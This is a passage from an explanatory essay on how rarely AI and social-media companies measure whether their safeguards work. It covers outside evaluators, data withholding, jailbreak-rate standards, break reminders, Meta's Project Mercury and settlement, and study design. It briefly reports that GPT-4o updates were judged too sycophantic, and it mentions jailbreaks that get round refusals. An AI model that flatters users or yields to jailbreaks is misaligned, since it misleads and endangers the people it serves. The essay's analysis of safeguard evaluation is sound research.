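| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, tools and staff | METR, within limits Anthropic can change | Anthropic, through redactions | Time series of internal measures |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training changes, flagged behaviour | Both, in an agreed scope | OpenAI, through redactions and control of staff statements | Comparison of models before and after a training change |
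| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved models from one training run | METR, within that run | OpenAI, through redactions | Comparison of stages of training |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests, old transcripts | Both, but OpenAI decides on further access | OpenAI, through redactions and a bar on internal-only models | Regrading of transcripts |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Largely OpenAI's needs | OpenAI, through redactions | Comparison of stages of training |
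| OpenAI and MIT | Trial participants' answers and use | Both | Either, as joint authors | Randomised trial |
| Article 40 | Data named in the regulator's request | Researchers, with the regulator's approval | Nobody, once the data arrive | Time series, difference-in-differences, past A/B tests |
| Donated chats | Donors' own histories | Researchers | Nobody | Comparison of the same people over time |

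### How much should companies be able to withhold?

Anthropic argues for limiting public disclosure because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and give the public their reasoned conclusions instead. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Companies have other reasons to be cautious, including their users' privacy and the risk that readers will misunderstand small, uncertain figures.

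These reasons do not all apply equally to the study of past safeguards. A delay makes sense if the finding reveals a working way around a filter, but knowing the average effect of last year's filter would help an attacker very little. The evidence that Anthropic withheld from METR's report included estimates of algorithmic progress, which a competitor could use. A safeguard's start date and the share of bad replies before and after it would not help anyone train a stronger model. Privacy is the most serious objection because crisis conversations are sensitive, but remote queries and weekly counts can answer many questions without exposing the conversations.

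Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. An outside expert's verdict is easier to trust when the profession has settled methods, as accounting does, and Cotra points out that research on losing control of AI has no such methods. Safeguard evaluation has better-established methods, but equally careful analysts can still disagree about which groups to compare. Readers need the underlying counts to see how much such choices affect the results.

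A company that chooses which safeguards outsiders study can mislead readers even if every analysis is honest. Suppose a company has introduced 20 safeguards, none of which works, and runs a two-sided test on each at the usual 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one safeguard will appear beneficial (1 − 0.975²⁰). If the company invites outsiders to study only that one, using the same data, they will reproduce the false result even if they make no mistakes. Outsiders could avoid this by choosing from a full list of the company's safeguards, preferably at random.

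An evaluator's dependence on the company is harder to remove. METR runs on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it can't do this work without access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect future access. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will, and adds that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies. METR's willingness to publish awkward findings suggests that it doesn't simply protect Anthropic, but Anthropic can still revoke its authority. Even without a new law, a contract could at least guarantee access for a fixed period, require the company to preserve relevant records from the day of a request, and let the evaluator announce publicly if the company ended the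 arrangement early.

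## Why are such studies so rarely done?

OpenAI's October 2025 figures are among the most detailed any AI company has published about a safeguard in use, but they include no comparison group and no series over time. Counts of broader kinds of research suggest that even this much is unusual. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five AI companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. Only four dealt with moderation and filtering, so at most four could have estimated a filter's effect on real users. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' concerned high-stakes areas such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. None addressed the risk of people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them.

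The collection probably misses some relevant work. Strauss and colleagues identified the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and excluded system cards, where companies report much of their safety testing. Their data also end before OpenAI published its replay study and Anthropic published its year of Claude ratings, though neither company was trying to estimate a particular safeguard's effect.

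Companies also promise little monitoring of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on checking whether safeguards remain effective, at 43% each, and six companies scored 10% or less. These scores measure written promises, so a company may do more than it has committed to.

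No company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Without a standard, a company can describe almost any later result as acceptable. A company could test the 1% standard with as few as 299 randomly chosen jailbreak attempts. If all of them failed, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attempts of that kind succeed.

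### The reminder to take a break

For months, OpenAI set aside the break reminder suggested by its joint study with MIT, and some employees doubted the study's quality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers behind the idea weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it.

The doubts were reasonable. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang, a co-author of the study, warned against reading the findings as proof that heavier use causes harm. But that uncertainty was a good reason to test the reminders, and OpenAI had time to run another month-long trial while the idea was on hold.

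When OpenAI eventually introduced the reminders alongside other safeguards, it had no ready baseline for judging them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that earlier in 2025 its investigators looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI could have built a baseline later only from the conversations it still had.

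The product team had little commercial reason to welcome the reminder feature. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of its success. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Reminders could be compatible with that goal, since someone who stops at midnight may come back the next day. But if a trial found that reminders reduced both distress and use, the team would have to choose openly between reducing distress and maintaining use.

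Testimony about Meta's Instagram describes that choice more directly. George Volichenko worked as a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023. In August 2026 he told a jury that about two in every 1,000 teenage users used the app's tools against excessive use, including a break reminder that users had to switch on themselves. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said Meta considered turning the reminder on by default but decided against it because it expected its core metrics to fall. He said managers feared having to explain a large decline to their superiors.

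An opt-in safeguard is also very hard to evaluate. Suppose that taking breaks improves a teenager's score on a wellbeing questionnaire by half a standard deviation, and that the evaluator offers the reminder to a random half of the participants. If d is the average effect across everyone offered it, the number of people needed in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the effect is:

n = 2 × 2.8² / d²

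| Design | Share who take breaks | Average effect (d) | People needed in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 0.2% | 0.001 | About 15.7 million |
| On by default | 50% (invented) | 0.25 | About 250 |

Comparing only the teenagers who switched the reminder on with those who didn't would need far fewer people. But teenagers who choose such a tool may already be more worried about their use, or more determined to cut it.

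### When findings end up in court

A company may also avoid research because the results could be used against it. In November 2025, lawyers for American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies filed a brief about a Meta study called Project Mercury, which began in 2019 according to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*. In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

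The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and internally dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) also describes messages in which one employee insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared silence about such findings to the tobacco industry's conduct. According to the plaintiffs, Meta told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

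Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotations. The underlying documents were not public at the time, so readers could not check either account.

The objection about media coverage may have some merit. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and if the news has led them to expect to feel better, they may report that they do. A follow-up study could have addressed this by asking participants what they expected, or by having some of them give up a different app. If Meta called off further work, as the plaintiffs allege, it lost the chance to find out whether its objection was correct.

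Project Mercury studied the effect of a product, but a company that studies a safeguard takes a similar legal risk. If the study finds no effect, a plaintiff can use it to argue that the company knew its users were unprotected. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, notes that the states suing Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and messages. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In a separate case in Tennessee, a senior Meta data analyst testified that the company should keep its user research internal, because a famous leak had shown that others would misinterpret and misrepresent it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*).

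Keeping results secret carries its own legal risk. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that the states also accused Meta of minimising or concealing its research findings. A company that never runs a study can't face that accusation, though plaintiffs may argue that it should have looked. Fear of lawsuits is therefore a stronger reason not to start a study than to hide a finished one.

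Vague promises are also legally safer. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. A company that promised a jailbreak rate below 1% would give the state something definite to enforce. And the new incident-reporting laws in Europe, California and New York don't require companies to publish estimates of whether their safeguards work.

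Strauss and colleagues call companies' secrecy about their logs a rational response to lawsuits and competition. They also blame researchers' tendency to see the model itself as the main source of danger and so neglect how people use it. Their counts can't show how much each cause matters. Universities don't sell chatbots, but their share of papers on high-stakes areas was only slightly higher than the companies'. Lack of access to data may explain much of that, and academics may also have been more interested in other questions.

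### Urgent harms and short-lived models

A better reason to avoid a holdback group is ethical. In the invented example of a second model that checks replies to people in crisis, the check reduced the share of bad conversations from about 7.7% to 5.1%. The holdback group had about 10,000 crisis conversations a week, so withholding the check from it for four weeks would lead to roughly 1,000 more bad conversations than releasing the check to everyone at once.

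That is a serious drawback, and a company may reasonably refuse to accept it when strong evidence supports the safeguard. Usually, though, the company doesn't know in advance whether the safeguard will help. Replika's removal of erotic role-play was meant to protect minors, and it probably hurt some adult users. If engineers plan to release a change gradually anyway, they can randomise which users get it first without making the average user wait longer. In the episodes above, OpenAI's staff and Meta reportedly gave reasons other than ethical concern.

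Urgency also leads companies to release several safeguards at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. A company can still separate them by randomly assigning each safeguard to half of its users, independently of the others. With three safeguards and 80,000 users, about 40,000 users would receive each safeguard and 40,000 would not, so each comparison would use the whole sample. Only one user in eight would start with no safeguard. The results are harder to interpret if one safeguard changes the effect of another, for example if people who have just seen a hotline number ignore a reminder to take a break.

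Models may also change before a study is finished. GPT-5 was in service for fourteen weeks, two weeks too few to collect eight weeks of data before and after a change. The OpenAI and MIT researchers ran their study in autumn 2024 and published it in March 2025. That same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's chief executive later called this and other updates too sycophantic. After the update, readers could no longer assume that the study's findings applied to the model people were using.

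How much this matters depends on the safeguard. A filter tuned to one model's mistakes may be useless with the next model. A break reminder depends on session length, so evidence that it gets people to stop is more likely to remain relevant.

### What companies may already know

Companies may do more of these studies than they publish. Before the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI tested several versions of GPT-4o on real users and compared how often people came back. Years before a jury heard the figure, Meta knew how few teenagers used Instagram's break reminder. Companies may well have similar data on many safeguards.

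Such tests can be enough for a company's own decisions if they measure the right outcome, which OpenAI's did not in April 2025. But unpublished results don't help anyone else. A rival company considering an opt-in break reminder in 2023 could have learned from Instagram's figures that hardly any teenagers would use it.

Tests before release are often cheaper and quicker than a study of real use, and they don't require withholding anything from people in danger. OpenAI's replay method predicted the direction of most large changes in misbehaviour. Outsiders can also test a new model quickly. In October 2025 Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave advice better suited to each condition. However, it missed harmful patterns in longer conversations.

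A company may need little more than this for a safeguard that only changes the wording of single replies, but that isn't true of break reminders and age limits, which work by changing what people do.

### Remedies from other fields

In medicine, researchers register trials to make selective reporting harder. Before they know the results, they publicly record which outcome they will measure, so readers can notice if the published report leaves it out. OpenAI's replay researchers also registered their hypotheses, and they reported that the data did not support the first one. This one example can't show that registration made them more candid, since people willing to register a plan may be more candid anyway.

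Stelling and colleagues report that, for models that need stronger safeguards, Anthropic's framework requires the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk. Publishing that specification would let outsiders check the results against it, but registering a study in advance can't help if a company never begins it.

Legal protection could make companies more willing to begin. Strauss and colleagues suggest American banking law as a model. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government or face penalties, and the law shields them from civil liability for reports made in good faith. A similar rule could let an AI company report that a safeguard had failed without risking a lawsuit over the report.

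Banks must keep their reports confidential, however, so a close copy of the system would inform regulators but not the public or other companies. Broad protection could also deprive injured people of their best evidence against a company that ignored its own findings. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by protecting only studies that companies publish promptly. Lawsuits also produce useful information. In OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026), Isabel Sunderland of the nonprofit Issue One says the thousands of internal documents released through the Meta trials are hugely important for researchers and lawmakers.

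The Meta settlement would compel the company to accept an independent audit of how it implements its safety features for teenagers and how well they work. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor would have access to Meta's staff, systems and data, except legally privileged material, and most obligations would last ten years. The auditor would report to a committee of state attorneys general and publish summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Tech Policy Press (*What's in Meta's teen social media settlement*) that the states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so the public would be unlikely to see the underlying data.

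Meta has also agreed to share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. It is too early to know what the auditor or the foundation will achieve, and much depends on how Meta introduces the changes, which include a feed that isn't personalised, hidden like counts and limits on filters that alter a person's appearance. If every teenager gets all of them on the same day, the auditor could confirm that they function but would struggle to tell which ones improved anyone's wellbeing.

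Part of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks. If they adopt these measures months after Meta, their teenage users could serve as a comparison group in the meantime. The comparison would be imperfect, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can spend the rest of the evening on TikTok.
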